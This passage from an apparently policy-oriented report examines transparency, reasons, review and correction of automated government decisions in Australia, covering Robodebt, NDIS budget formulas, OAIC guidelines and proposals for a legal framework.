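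Two other changes could affect automated systems indirectly. Agencies would have to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", and one factor would be how open they are about their methods and purposes. But this test would not apply where an Australian law requires or authorises the handling, and that exception probably covers much of the information agencies use to decide claims. The draft would also require notices about collecting personal information to be concise and easy to understand. An agency would have to give the purpose of the collection, but "to assess your claim" might be enough, with no mention of a program.

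The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December 2026, so anyone who wants a right to an explanation could still ask the government to add one before introducing the bill.

### What agencies should publish under freedom-of-information law

The Freedom of Information Act 1982 is best known for letting people request documents. It also requires agencies to publish their "operational information", meaning the rules, guidelines and practices that help them make decisions affecting the public, without waiting for a request. The OAIC oversees this law too, and on 27 July 2026 it updated its guidelines to cover automated decision-making expressly. Under the OAIC's *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme*, an agency that automates decisions should publish:

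- the legislation that authorises it to do so
- the type of system, such as rules-based or machine learning
- the kinds of decisions involved, with simple examples where possible
- any policies on when and how it uses automation

This duty is broader than the one in the Privacy Act because it includes decisions about companies and decisions that use no personal information. It can also cover AI that a contractor uses on an agency's behalf, if the contract entitles the agency to the relevant documents. Where the two duties overlap, an agency can link to its privacy policy instead of repeating its contents, according to the OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30* (2026).

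The final July guidelines are weaker than the OAIC's January proposal in one respect. The OAIC had recommended that every agency with legal authority to automate decisions publish whether it does so. Under the final guidelines, an agency that does not use this authority need not say so. The change saves agencies almost no work, but outsiders cannot tell whether an agency that publishes nothing makes no automated decisions or has failed to disclose them.

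### The review of 23 agencies

That ambiguity also limits the main Australian study of disclosure, the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Its January 2026 findings refer to 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. The OAIC did not ask them whether they do, so it would be wrong to report that 23 agencies automate decisions and only four admit it.

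In October 2025, reviewers searched each agency's website, AI transparency statement and plan for publishing information to see whether a member of the public could find out, through fairly simple searches, that the agency used automated decision-making. If the agency had not disclosed any use, they looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reports.

| What the agency published | Agencies |
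|---|---|
| A statement that it automates decisions | 4 |
| A reference to automated decision-making, without confirming any use | 9 |
| Nothing about it | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decision-making. One mentioned having such a policy, but the reviewers could not find it on the agency's website.

Four of the 23 agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they automate decisions, but this is not a compliance rate, because some of the others may have had nothing to disclose. The report's summary counts two agencies that probably automated decisions without disclosing it, while its table of results shows three. If those three and the four that disclosed were the only agencies automating decisions, the disclosure rate would be 57 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because the search for outside evidence could easily miss agencies that automate decisions.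 It found nothing about one of the four that disclosed, and small agencies attract less press coverage than the tax office.

The review identified 64 statutes that permit automation, while the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts a year earlier. New laws or a broader definition may explain some of the difference. The government would need to settle which laws permit automation before it could run a reliable public register.

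The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation were the tax office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Each did something others could copy. Veterans' Affairs, for example, listed the services where it may automate decisions and all the laws that authorise it. But the OAIC found that none of the four was clear about how it used automation. Nine months later, the Ombudsman criticised one of the four, the health department, for not adequately explaining its aged care tool.

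### What AI transparency statements reveal

The federal AI policy separately requires most agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. The first were due by the end of February 2025. That year, researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society looked for statements from 224 federal bodies. They easily found 29, and a more thorough search brought the total to 101, or 45 per cent. Some of the other bodies were exempt, so fewer than 55 per cent broke the rule. But the statements that took a thorough search to find are not much use to the public.

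Agencies had made 436 changes to their statements by mid-2026, according to ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline*, which compares the statements every day. But the number of edits is a poor guide to quality. The OAIC's own statement went through 12 versions in about a year, with only one substantive change, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. Until 23 October 2026, the statement said that the OAIC did not use AI for any of its functions. The new version, which has a row of Xs in place of its "last updated" date, discloses several uses, including summarising and sorting documents in regulatory cases. It also commits the OAIC not to use AI for statutory decisions.

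Even an up-to-date statement can be vague. In 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA, added a heading about decision-making and administrative action to its statement. Under it, ACMA says that AI supports such work without making final decisions, and gives software development and testing as examples. A business that deals with ACMA could not tell from this which decisions about it involve AI.

A statement about AI can also distract from simpler automation. One regulator in the OAIC's review said that it did not use AI in decision-making without human oversight, but its website did not indicate that its online portal automatically calculated fees. The regulator's statement was still true because a fee calculator is not AI.

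### The UK's compulsory records

The UK requires a separate record for each system. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body fills in a template with a short description for general readers, followed by details of the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. The standard covers statistical models and other complex algorithms as well as AI. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, and later for some of their agencies. The requirement is a government policy, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring it.

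Departments were slow to publish records. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that none had done so since the standard became compulsory. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the public collection contained 33 records by January 2025. The collection has grown since then, but without a complete list of the systems in use, nobody outside government can say what share it covers.

A completed record can be very useful. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, used the record for the UK's benefit-advance model to disclose its blind review of a control group. An Australian AI statement normally describes an agency's use of AI as a whole, so it would have no obvious place for such a detail. The UK template is worth copying, but an Australian version would also need a deadline for each system and someone to check for missing records.

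### The argument over publishing business rules

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that agencies release their business rules and algorithms (Recommendation 17.1), but the July guidelines state that disclosing the type of system "will usually not require publication of the rules and algorithms".

The Attorney-General's Department had argued for something close to this. In its May 2026 submission, *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*, it warned that publishing technical details could raise "intellectual property, national security or fraud concerns". The final guidelines repeat that phrase. The department is also developing the framework that is supposed to answer recommendation 17.1, which suggests the framework may not require publication of the rules. Some publication duties are still likely. The Australian Taxation Office said in its own submission that it expected the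 framework to include them.

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the best argument for publishing a program's rules. From April 2022 the law let officials decide whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment, but the program cancelled it whenever the official recorded no reasonable excuse. A welfare lawyer who could compare the program's rule with the law would probably have noticed the conflict. Outside lawyers noticed it only in September 2023, while advising on something else, after the program had cancelled roughly 600 payments.

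Publication does not guarantee that an agency will correct a mistake. Critics of Robodebt had worked out and publicised the averaging method by early 2017, but the scheme continued until late 2019.

The fraud objection is strongest for programs that decide whom to investigate. Suppose a program flags people whose declared income is more than A$1,000 below the tax office's figure. If the agency published that threshold, a dishonest claimant could understate their income by A$990 without being flagged. The objection is much weaker for rules that determine entitlements, since these should only restate the law. For example, knowing that the first A$150 of fortnightly income does not reduce a payment doesn't help anyone cheat.

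Suppliers have a fair interest in protecting their software, and the industry body BSA wants transparency rules to preserve intellectual property. But an agency can publish the rules it gave a supplier without publishing the supplier's code, and it can put this in the contract. Cost is also a reasonable objection. The ATO says it relies on a "vast number" of routine tools and that describing them all would be expensive and not very informative. An agency could start by describing the systems with the highest risk grades.

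The OAIC also points out that algorithms may not help the public understand a decision. This is true for most people, but the royal commission wanted the rules released to independent experts, who could explain any problems to everyone else.

There are several options between full publication and secrecy:

| Option | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only the principles for using automation | Whether the agency has a sensible policy | Any unlawful rule, including income averaging |
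| Publish entitlement rules but withhold fraud thresholds | Whether the rules match the Act | Unfair selection for investigation |
| Give auditors or researchers private access | The whole system, including fraud checks | Nothing in principle, but the public must trust the auditors |
| Provide a public test version | The result for any invented case | Faults in cases that nobody tries |

Section 10 of the Freedom of Information Act is a good guide to which rules to withhold. It protects people from a disadvantage they could lawfully have avoided if they had known information the agency should have published. The OAIC's example is a closing date that appears only in an unpublished document. By the same logic, if a program refuses claims with a gap in the address history, the agency should publish that rule so honest people can fill the gap. The agency could still withhold a threshold that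 would mainly help someone hide a false claim.

Confidential audits are especially important when rules are withheld, because outsiders can't see whether a fraud model treats groups unequally. An Australian agency could give the Ombudsman or a university the kind of access that Amsterdam gave journalists. It should also disclose publicly that it has withheld something. The July guidelines ask agencies to note this only in an internal register.

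### Notice and reasons for the person affected

Federal agencies seem to have no general duty to tell a person that a program decided their case. Some agencies warn people in advance, as Services Australia does in the privacy notices for services that use or may use automation. But a person who reads that a service "may" use automation still does not know whether a program later refused their claim.

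Victoria's information regulator, OVIC, expects more of the state bodies it oversees, at least for AI. Under its *Public transparency when using AI and automated systems* (2025), these bodies should tell people at the time when an AI system is dealing with them directly. If a system significantly affects people, the body should disclose that it uses the system and explain in general terms what it is for and how it works. This applies even if the system only makes recommendations, as long as the body relies on them.

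Telling people that a decision was automated is separate from telling them why it was made. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), the High Court held that officials have no general common-law duty to give reasons for their decisions. But under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a person affected by many kinds of federal decision can ask for a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons. The agency normally has 28 days to provide it. Some decisions are exempt, and people need to know that they can ask.

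When a program decides alone, nobody has any reasons at the time, so an official has to reconstruct them from the system's records. An agency that did not keep the data and the version of the rules it used can only guess. In aged care, if the law requires the delegate to adopt whatever level the algorithm produces, "the algorithm produced level 3" may be a complete legal reason, but it does not explain to a person who needed level 5 why they got level 3.

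The two notices below are for the same invented refusal. Mia has claimed a study payment of up to A$400 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. A poor notice might read:

> You do not meet the income requirements for Study Payment. We used an automated process to assess your claim. Our privacy policy has more information about automation. You may have review rights.

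This notice discloses the automation, and nothing in it is false. But Mia cannot tell which income the program counted, so she has no way to check the result. A useful notice would give her the figures:

> We refused your claim for Study Payment on 23 November 2026 because, according to our records, you earned too much from 2 to 15 November. A computer program made this decision, and the head of the department is legally responsible for it. Using information from your employer, Harbour Cafe, the program counted A$980 in income (A$490 on 5 November and A$490 on 6 November). We reduce the payment by half of any income above A$150. Half of A$830 is A$415, which is more than the full payment of A$400. You could get some payment if your income was below A$950. If a figure is wrong, you can call us or send a payslip. You can also ask for a person to review this decision by 21 December 2026. Both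 are free.

Mia can see at once that the program counted one payslip twice. Her real income was A$490, so she should receive A$230 a fortnight (400 − 0.5 × 340). The useful notice takes longer to read, but the agency would need to design it only once, because the program already has all the figures. Staff should test the notice by asking a few claimants, including people with limited English, to find a planted mistake.

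When an agency uses a machine-learning system, it often cannot give a calculation that a person could follow. It can still list the information the system used and where that information came from. It can also rerun the case with one detail changed and tell the person whether the result would have been different. It should not have a language model write the reasons afterwards, because those may not be the real reasons. If an official made the final decision, the notice should give that official's own reasons, including what they thought of the system's recommendation.

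## Reviewing and correcting wrong decisions

Mia, the invented student, can see from her notice that the program counted her payslip twice. She still has to persuade someone to correct the mistake, and she loses A$230 each fortnight until they do.

### One claimant's route

Suppose social security law covers Mia's payment. Her quickest option is to call the agency, since a staff member who sees the duplicate payslip may be able to fix the error. She can also ask a subject-matter expert for an explanation. Carney says that around 2022 this optional step replaced a compulsory reconsideration by the original decision-maker, and worries that people will think it is compulsory too.

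If the call fails, she can ask for internal review by an authorised review officer in the same agency. The target for completing a review is 49 days, by which time she would be owed another A$805, but Carney notes that some reviews take much longer. She must finish this stage before she can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which is independent of the agency. The tribunal reconsiders the facts and the law and makes the "correct or preferable" decision. It charges nothing for social security cases. If she loses, she can have a second tribunal hearing without permission, a right that people challenging most other federal decisions don't have.

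Judicial review would suit Mia badly because it mainly corrects errors of law, and counting a payslip twice may be an error of fact. The lack of evidence in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case, by contrast, was an error of law.

| Route | What it could do for Mia | What it could not do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the agency | Correct the income figure | Force the agency to agree | Possibly the same day |
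| Internal review | Replace the decision | Correct the program | Target of 49 days |
| ART | Replace the decision | Correct the program, or pay more than the Act allows | No general deadline |
| Federal Court | Set aside an unlawful decision, usually so that the agency decides again | Choose the outcome it thinks best | Usually 28 days to apply, then often months |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigate, and recommend changes to her case or the whole system | Order the agency to do anything | No general deadline |

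Review is only possible once an agency has made a decision. During Robodebt, the welfare department often refused or delayed making the formal decision that people needed before they could go to the tribunal. Some automated steps are also not legally decisions. Carney would let jobseekers appeal when a tool assigns them to a type of employment service, because the assignment affects whether they can meet the conditions of their payment. He would not allow appeals when a program selects people for investigation, because an official choosing cases would impose the same burden. That burden can be heavy, as the home visits in Amsterdam show, but an appeal would probably come too late to prevent it, so testing the program for bias is a better protection.

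In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department put forward three options for merits review. People could have a right to internal and external review of every automated decision, to external review alone, or to external review only where they would have that right if a human had made the decision. The last option fits most easily with existing Acts, but it would also keep the gaps in those Acts.

The Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 may change some of these routes. LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, lists it among recent legal developments, separately from an item on automated decisions. It is unclear whether the bill has any special rule for automation. Even without one, it could affect automated decisions, because general review law applies to them too. A lawyer should check whether the bill changes the definition of a decision, the time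 limits or the grounds for review.

### Replacing a decision without an appeal

A substitution power lets an official replace an automated decision with a new one. Someone wrongly denied a payment could then receive it without a review. The 2024 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department leaves open who should have this power and how broad it should be.

Many existing Acts give the power to correct an automated decision to a senior official or a delegate. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council recommended that decision-makers consult a senior officer before overriding an expert system. This guards against careless changes but slows simple corrections.

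The paper describes three possible grounds for replacing a decision:

- The decision is incorrect, and the law allows only one right answer. Mia's case fits this.
- Several answers are lawful, and another is preferable. This suits decisions that involve discretion.
- The new decision is better for the person.

Allowing only favourable changes protects people from losing money because of the agency's mistake, but it can also leave the mistake in place. Suppose a program has overpaid a man by A$60 a fortnight for a year. If officials could make only favourable changes, the overpayments would continue. Correcting the decision from its original date would leave him owing A$1,560, while correcting it from today would stop the overpayments without creating a debt.

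The decision whether to backdate corrections can involve billions of dollars. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) cites an audit of the system that calculates the age pension. The auditors estimated underpayments of A$1.33 billion and overpayments of A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Backdating every correction would therefore take more from pensioners than it gave them.

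Most laws on automated decisions do not say when a replacement decision takes effect. Under social security law, someone who seeks review within 13 weeks of being notified can generally get arrears from the original date, but someone who asks later may get them only from the date of the request. This rule encourages people to act promptly, but it is harsh on those who could not have known the program was wrong.

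Some people will have relied on a wrong decision that favoured them. Some laws waive a debt if the person received the money in good faith and repaying it would cause severe financial hardship. Other laws treat what the person did in reliance on the decision as lawful. For example, if a program wrongly issued a drone noise certificate, such a rule could protect an operator who had already flown. The operator should not be able to keep flying a drone that breaks the noise limits, because the neighbours' interests also matter.

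A sensible default would be to backdate corrections that help the person affected and apply other corrections only from the date they are made, unless the person caused the mistake or knew about it. Most existing frameworks do not require officials to replace a decision when they find an error, and the paper suggests requiring them at least to consider doing so.

### The new way of setting disability budgets

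The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) will soon test many of these choices. The agency that runs it, the NDIA, currently builds a person's plan from decisions about individual supports. Under "new framework planning", it will assess the person's needs and use a formula to turn the results into a total budget. Adults will start moving to the new system in April 2027, instead of mid-2026 as previously planned, and the government expects to finish moving everyone by December 2030.

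The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes an assessment in four parts:

1. An NDIA assessor interviews the person about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and records how often they need support and how much. The questions come from a modified version of a tool called I-CAN version 6.
2. A questionnaire covers the person's circumstances, including their home, work, equipment and help from family.
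3. Some people have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, on subjects such as epilepsy or home modifications. Most of these rely on reports from health professionals.
4. Rules translate the answers into the categories of support the person needs.

The budget rules then calculate the funding for each of 18 categories in different ways. A complex home modification needs a quote, while a manual wheelchair may have a set market price. Behaviour support has fixed funding levels. For help at home, the NDIA estimates the hours needed and multiplies them by an hourly cost. It may then adjust the amount, for example if the person lives in a remote area.

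Eight of the categories go into a flexible budget, which the person can spend on most kinds of NDIS support. The other ten are for stated purposes, such as home modifications. An NDIA delegate checks that the assessment report is complete, reviews the budget and approves the plan.

Suppose the rules convert a person's answers into 14 hours of help a week at A$70 an hour. That part of the budget would be 14 × 70 × 52 = A$50,960 a year. This calculation needs no AI, but deciding which answers should lead to 14 hours is harder. As of August, the department had not published the formulas for that step. The NDIA was still testing them in mock assessments, and the department promised draft rules later in the year.

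An NDIA spokesperson has said that I-CAN is "not an automated system" because trained assessors use it. Brennan and colleagues reply that a human makes a process less automated only if they have real power over the outcome. They cite press reports that staff will not be able to change the funding amount the tool produces. If so, the assessor's role would be much like the one in aged care.

### What the tribunal can change

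Critics say that the tribunal will be able to order a new assessment but not set the budget itself. *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a guide by Carevo, which sells services in the disability sector, makes the strongest claim, that the tribunal will lose the authority to alter a plan or change its funding. As evidence it quotes Desmond Lee, who told NDIA staff that "the tribunal can order the agency to conduct another assessment". He said the law requires the NDIA to carry out that assessment itself.

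Carevo's claim goes further than what Lee said. Lee was describing what happens when the assessment does not reflect a person's circumstances, and did not say that the tribunal must accept a budget the NDIA has calculated wrongly.

According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), the tribunal has the same powers as the NDIA delegate and applies the same rules. It can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget method correctly. It can also review funding periods, who manages the money and restrictions on how the person spends it.

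But the delegate's own powers are limited. The NDIA must calculate the budget by applying a method set out in rules to the information in the assessment report, as the NDIS's *a new way of planning* explains. The tribunal cannot choose a figure that the method does not produce. Dan's prospects therefore depend on where the mistake is:

| Mistake | What the tribunal can apparently do |
|---|---|
| The NDIA's calculation uses 10 hours, though the rules give 14 | Apply the rules correctly, raising the amount from A$36,400 to A$50,960 |
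| The assessor recorded that Dan needs help to shower once a week, but he needs it every day | Arrange a new assessment of all or part of his needs, then apply the rules to the new answers |
| The answers and the calculation are right, but his muscle spasms make each task take twice as long and the formula ignores this | Nothing, unless the rules allow an adjustment |

The tribunal should be able to correct a miscalculated budget. It mostly cannot do so when the assessment is at fault, although a tribunal with the delegate's powers could presumably approve the new budget itself. The department does not spell this out. A court could strike down a budget rule that went beyond the Act, but not simply because the rule provided too little money.

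The change still disadvantages people who appeal. Today the tribunal can consider whether a support is reasonable and necessary for a particular person, but under the new system the formula will determine much of that. Asking for a new assessment is also risky, because the result can be lower.

Many people have used the current power. Carevo reports 7,132 new NDIS appeals in the year to June 2025, up 76 per cent from the year before, and says that the decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. As with the aged care reviews, the 73 per cent covers only contested decisions and is not an error rate for all plans. Still, the tribunal would have been much less useful if it could not have changed those decisions.

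### The government's reasons and the objections

The government argues that the current process is costly, slow and inconsistent because the NDIA has no standard way to record what support people need. It expects a common method to produce fairer budgets and fewer disputes. Another reason for the change is the cost of the scheme, which is growing "at a far higher rate than any other comparable program", according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026). A formula could well make budgets more consistent, but it could also reduce disputes by narrowing what people can dispute. A fall in appeals after 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that decisions had improved.

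A separate law gives the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) wider powers to automate decisions. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). As introduced, the bill allowed programs to take actions that involve discretion or judgement. It also let the minister add to the list of provisions that the NDIA could automate. Brennan and colleagues knew of no Australian precedent for such express permission to automate discretion.

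Critics also objected to the bill's substitution power. Only the NDIA's chief executive could replace a computer's decision, and could not delegate the power. If programs made a million decisions a year and one in a thousand needed replacing, the chief executive would have four to consider every working day. The bill did not require the chief executive to consider a request. The government's summaries of its later amendments mention no change to this rule.

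Brennan and colleagues feared that the rule might also restrict internal review, since the chief executive cannot review their own decisions. That seems less likely, because the bill stated that the substitution power did not limit other review rights.

Disability groups wanted much tighter limits. *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), by the advocacy group People with Disability Australia, proposed an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making. A complete ban could slow routine payments that computer programs handle well. Brennan and colleagues suggested a narrower rule that would let programs exercise discretion only where this clearly benefited the person. Approvals would stay quick, and refusals would go to an official.

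People also objected to judging a system they could not see. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing consulted on other parts of the new planning system in early 2026 and received 1,518 responses. Its *NDIS Rules* reports that respondents strongly wanted more information about the assessment and budget rules. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy reports fears of "robo-planning" and argues that treating everyone the same way is unfair if the standard is hidden and does not fit their needs.

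Parliament added some protections. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the NDIA must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week's notice can warn people, but it is hardly enough time to test or change a system. An independent review in 2029 must also examine how the new law has affected rights to review and appeal. Many people will have new plans by then, though the rollout will not be complete.

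The August amendments are more useful to individuals. If the NDIA takes more than 90 days to answer a request to reassess a plan, the law treats the request as refused, so the person can seek review. This closes the kind of gap that the welfare department exploited during Robodebt, though the person may have to appeal without knowing why the NDIA refused. The NDIA must also tell people about a debt and the reason for it, and give participants 28 days to respond before it decides whether to recover the money, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

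### Why winning an appeal does not repair the system

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts (roughly 400 of 794,000) reached the tribunal. Some people may have succeeded at internal review, but nobody knows how many.

When someone successfully challenged a Robodebt debt, the ruling did not help anyone else. The tribunal ruled against Robodebt in about 210 first-level cases, and the government appealed against none of them. First-level hearings were private and the decisions were unpublished. An appeal would have led to a public ruling. The department could therefore cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method on everyone else. At its peak, Robodebt raised about 20,000 debts a week, so another 140,000 people could have received one during a 49-day review.

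Parliament has since tried to make individual cases inform decisions across the wider system. The Administrative Review Tribunal can publish anonymised versions of important social security decisions and send significant cases to a panel of senior members, whose rulings other members must take into account. The tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and the revived Administrative Review Council. An agency that receives such a referral has three months to tell the council what it has done.

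The first referral, in December 2024, followed a ruling that the welfare department had apparently assigned someone's income to the wrong fortnights. The department had already paused recovery of similar debts. In March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry, and the process does not guarantee that an agency will correct every case.

The tribunal also has to see a problem before it can report it. It never detected the 985 unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments. If they had reached it at the same rate as Robodebt debts, its chance of seeing even one would have been only about 39 per cent. It would then have had to recognise a fault that the department had missed for more than a year.

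### Correcting every affected case

Correcting a faulty system's decisions includes finding affected people who have not complained. For example, if an agency refused 100,000 claims while its program was counting some payslips twice, it would have to work out which of those refusals were wrong.

To prevent further harm, the agency should send new refusals to officials until it has corrected and retested the program. It can keep paying claims the program grants, although some of those payments will be too low. It must also preserve the old data and business rules so that it can find the affected cases.

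To find the people affected, staff could search for two equal payments from the same employer within a few days. Some matches will be genuine separate payments, such as pay for two identical shifts, so someone has to check them. The search may also miss people. If it flags 12,000 refusals, and a random check of 300 of the other 88,000 finds no errors, the fault could still affect about 1 per cent of the 88,000, or 880 people. The agency also has to search the claims it granted and the cases where an internal reviewer upheld the mistake.

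When an agency recalculates past decisions, it should apply the law in force at the time of each one. It must test the repair as carefully as a new system, since one repair to the jobseeker system created another fault. A program can recalculate a payment that involved no discretion, but where the original decision required discretion, an official has to consider what should have happened. If evidence has disappeared because the agency took years to find the fault, the person should get the benefit of the doubt.

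The agency should repay people without making them apply. It should also reverse any consequences of the mistake, such as a penalty or the loss of another benefit. If arrears run only from the date a person asks for review, someone who never knew about the fault could receive nothing for the past. The agency needs a legal power to backdate these corrections, or it may have to rely on discretionary compensation.

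The agency should tell each person what went wrong, how it worked out the new amount and how to challenge it. It should send the first notice before it finishes the recalculation, so that nobody borrows money or sells a car to repay a debt they may not owe. It should also publish how many people it has found, repaid and failed to reach.

Governments can decide that fixing an automated system costs too much. In the UK, people with irregular earnings faced sharp swings in their Universal Credit because of how its automated system assigned income to months. Carney reports that the government refused to change the general scheme after adverse findings, and successfully argued that rebuilding it would be too expensive. Cost is a fair reason not to trace an error of a few cents in every case, but a much weaker reason to leave someone without enough money for rent, especially when the agency chose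 a system that was hard to correct.

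## Deciding what is compulsory and who enforces it

Most of the checks described so far are optional for most systems. An agency that automates a pension calculation with fixed rules has no specific duty to grade the system's risk, sample its results or search for everyone it has underpaid. The government has to decide which checks to make compulsory, which systems they apply to, and who will notice if an agency skips them.

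### Guidance, policy or statute

| Form | Existing example | Who can change it | If an agency ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions | The body that wrote it | Possible criticism after something goes wrong |
| Policy | The federal AI policy | The government, without Parliament | Usually an internal matter |
| Statute | Chaney's bill, if Parliament passed it | Parliament | Whatever the Act provides, and possibly a court challenge |

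Guidance and policies are easy to update, which matters when the technology changes every few months. But the most important rules change slowly. The Attorney-General's Department still relies on principles that the Administrative Review Council published in 2004. One is that agencies must regularly update their systems. Parliament could have put that requirement in an Act 20 years ago, and it would still be current.

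The main argument for a statute is that a policy can't do everything that is needed. Only Parliament can amend the 46 Acts that already authorise automation. An Act could also bind bodies such as the NDIA, which the AI policy only encourages to comply, and give people rights they could enforce in court. Sarah Sacher and Edward Santow (2025) of the Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, want the government to audit all the existing provisions and amend those that lack safeguards. They also want each agency to write its own detailed rules, for example in regulations. That would suit agencies that do very different work, but without firm minimum standards it could reproduce the patchwork that the Robodebt royal commission criticised.

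New bills are already subject to something between a policy and a law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects any new provision on automated decisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards, and tells departments to ask the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements. That department therefore seems to have a working standard for new bills. Publishing it would be an easy first step and would let MPs see whether each bill meets it.

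### Which systems the rules should cover

The technology industry wants the framework to treat AI separately from simpler automation. AIIA's *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* defines automated decision-making as the use of fixed rules, and warns of "scope creep" if the framework does not distinguish it from AI. The concern is reasonable because a program that multiplies a rate by a number of days does not need the tests that a machine-learning system needs.

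Most of the other submissions argue for covering both. *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* argues that the rules should depend on how governments use a system rather than on the kind of technology. Sacher and Santow also favour technology-neutral law, but would let an agency use AI in administrative decisions only if it could show that the system follows the legislation, that its answers to the same inputs do not get worse over time, and that it can give reasons for a decision or help an official give them.

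That combination gives the industry most of the distinction it wants while still covering systems like Robodebt. The government has called its framework technology-neutral, so it has probably decided to cover both kinds, although it could still add rules for AI.

There is more disagreement about how much a program must contribute to a decision for the framework to apply. Sacher and Santow would cover a decision if automation was "material" to it and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. OAIC's *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government* recommends a broad definition that includes programs that only support a decision, for example by giving a risk score or ruling out some of an official's options. The Attorney-General's Department is concerned that broad coverage would cost agencies money without clearly helping anyone.

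The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, replied in his January 2025 submission that agencies sometimes fail to recognise how their actions affect people. If the safeguards applied only to steps that directly affected someone's rights, an agency that misjudged the effect would skip them. He also pointed to a case in which the European Union's top court treated a company's automatic credit score as an automated decision, even though a human at the bank nominally decided whether to lend. A similar rule in Australia would remove the advantage of describing a system as only making recommendations.

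### One standard, or duties that rise with risk

Nearly everyone accepts that riskier systems need more checks, but they disagree about how to treat the least risky ones. AIIA would exclude these from the full framework and says human oversight cannot be a "blanket requirement". The Attorney-General's Department gives a good example of why. If the law leaves no discretion, an official would have to reach the same result, so sending every refusal to an official takes time and money without helping the applicant.

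But an agency can rate a system's risk too low, and if the framework excludes low-risk systems, nobody may ever find out. Anderson is sceptical about relying on these assessments. He wrote that making a particular approach compulsory "provides no guarantee of meaningful safeguards", and would prefer a law that makes it very clear when agencies should not automate.

The framework could sensibly require every system that decides claims or entitlements to have a legal basis, an entry in a public register, some testing and a way to correct mistakes. It could require human review, outside experts and group tests only for systems at higher grades. For the Medicare rebate program, the minimum might take a few days' work a year, and people outside the agency could use the register entry to question the program's low grade.

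### Whether to ban automated discretion

Anderson wants the law to prohibit agencies from using automated systems to make decisions that require discretion. He considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee compliance with administrative law, but was not persuaded that any agency could meaningfully guarantee this or promise to fix everything promptly if the system failed. Sacher and Santow would allow exceptions in exceptional circumstances, on human rights grounds.

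The government's 2026 National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) bill, as introduced, allowed computer programs to make discretionary decisions. If the framework banned this, ministers would have to amend that legislation or exempt it from the ban.

Brennan and colleagues suggested a narrower rule for the NDIS, which would let computer programs exercise discretion only in a person's favour. That rule would suit the whole government better than a complete ban.

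A ban also has an unsolved weakness, which is that Parliament or a minister can replace the discretion with a formula, leaving no discretion to automate. On the health department's reading, the aged care rules already work this way, since they give the delegate no choice of funding level. If so, a ban would not cover that system, even though the system's critics object to the same lack of human judgement that a ban is meant to prevent. A framework would therefore also need a test for when a formula is an acceptable substitute for judgement, or a requirement for an override when the formula clearly fails.

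### Security, law enforcement and commercial secrets

The Attorney-General's Department suggested that agencies could be exempt from transparency rules and safeguards if, for example, publication would affect national security or reveal trade secrets. AIIA wants exemptions limited to national security, law enforcement and low-risk processes, and reviewed periodically. Sacher and Santow oppose broad exemptions for any government body. They propose requiring police, defence and security agencies to write rules for their own systems, and requiring any exemption to be justified under international human rights law.

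Much of this dispute goes away if the framework has separate rules for publishing a system's details and for checking the system. An agency may have good reason not to tell the public which travel patterns trigger a border search, but it should still test whether the program selects the right people. Anderson points out that the Administrative Review Tribunal already reviews security assessments by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, while protecting secret information. A security-cleared auditor could check a program in much the same way.

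Commercial secrets may cause more trouble in practice, because Anderson expects agencies to buy most of their systems from companies. He cites two state cases from 2022 in which people used freedom-of-information law to ask how a supplier's program worked. One program assessed behavioural interviews in Victoria, and the other calculated private rental subsidies in New South Wales. Both requests failed because the supplier had the information and the agency did not legally "hold" it.

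Federal law may have a similar gap. Agencies must arrange to get certain documents from contractors, but the OAIC warns that this duty applies to contracts for services to someone outside government, so it may not cover a company that supplies a risk rating to the agency itself. The framework could close the gap by requiring every contract to give the agency the business rules, test results and logs, and to let an auditor inspect the system. Agencies should have to secure these terms before they sign, since a supplier has little reason to agree to them afterwards.

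### What should follow from a breach

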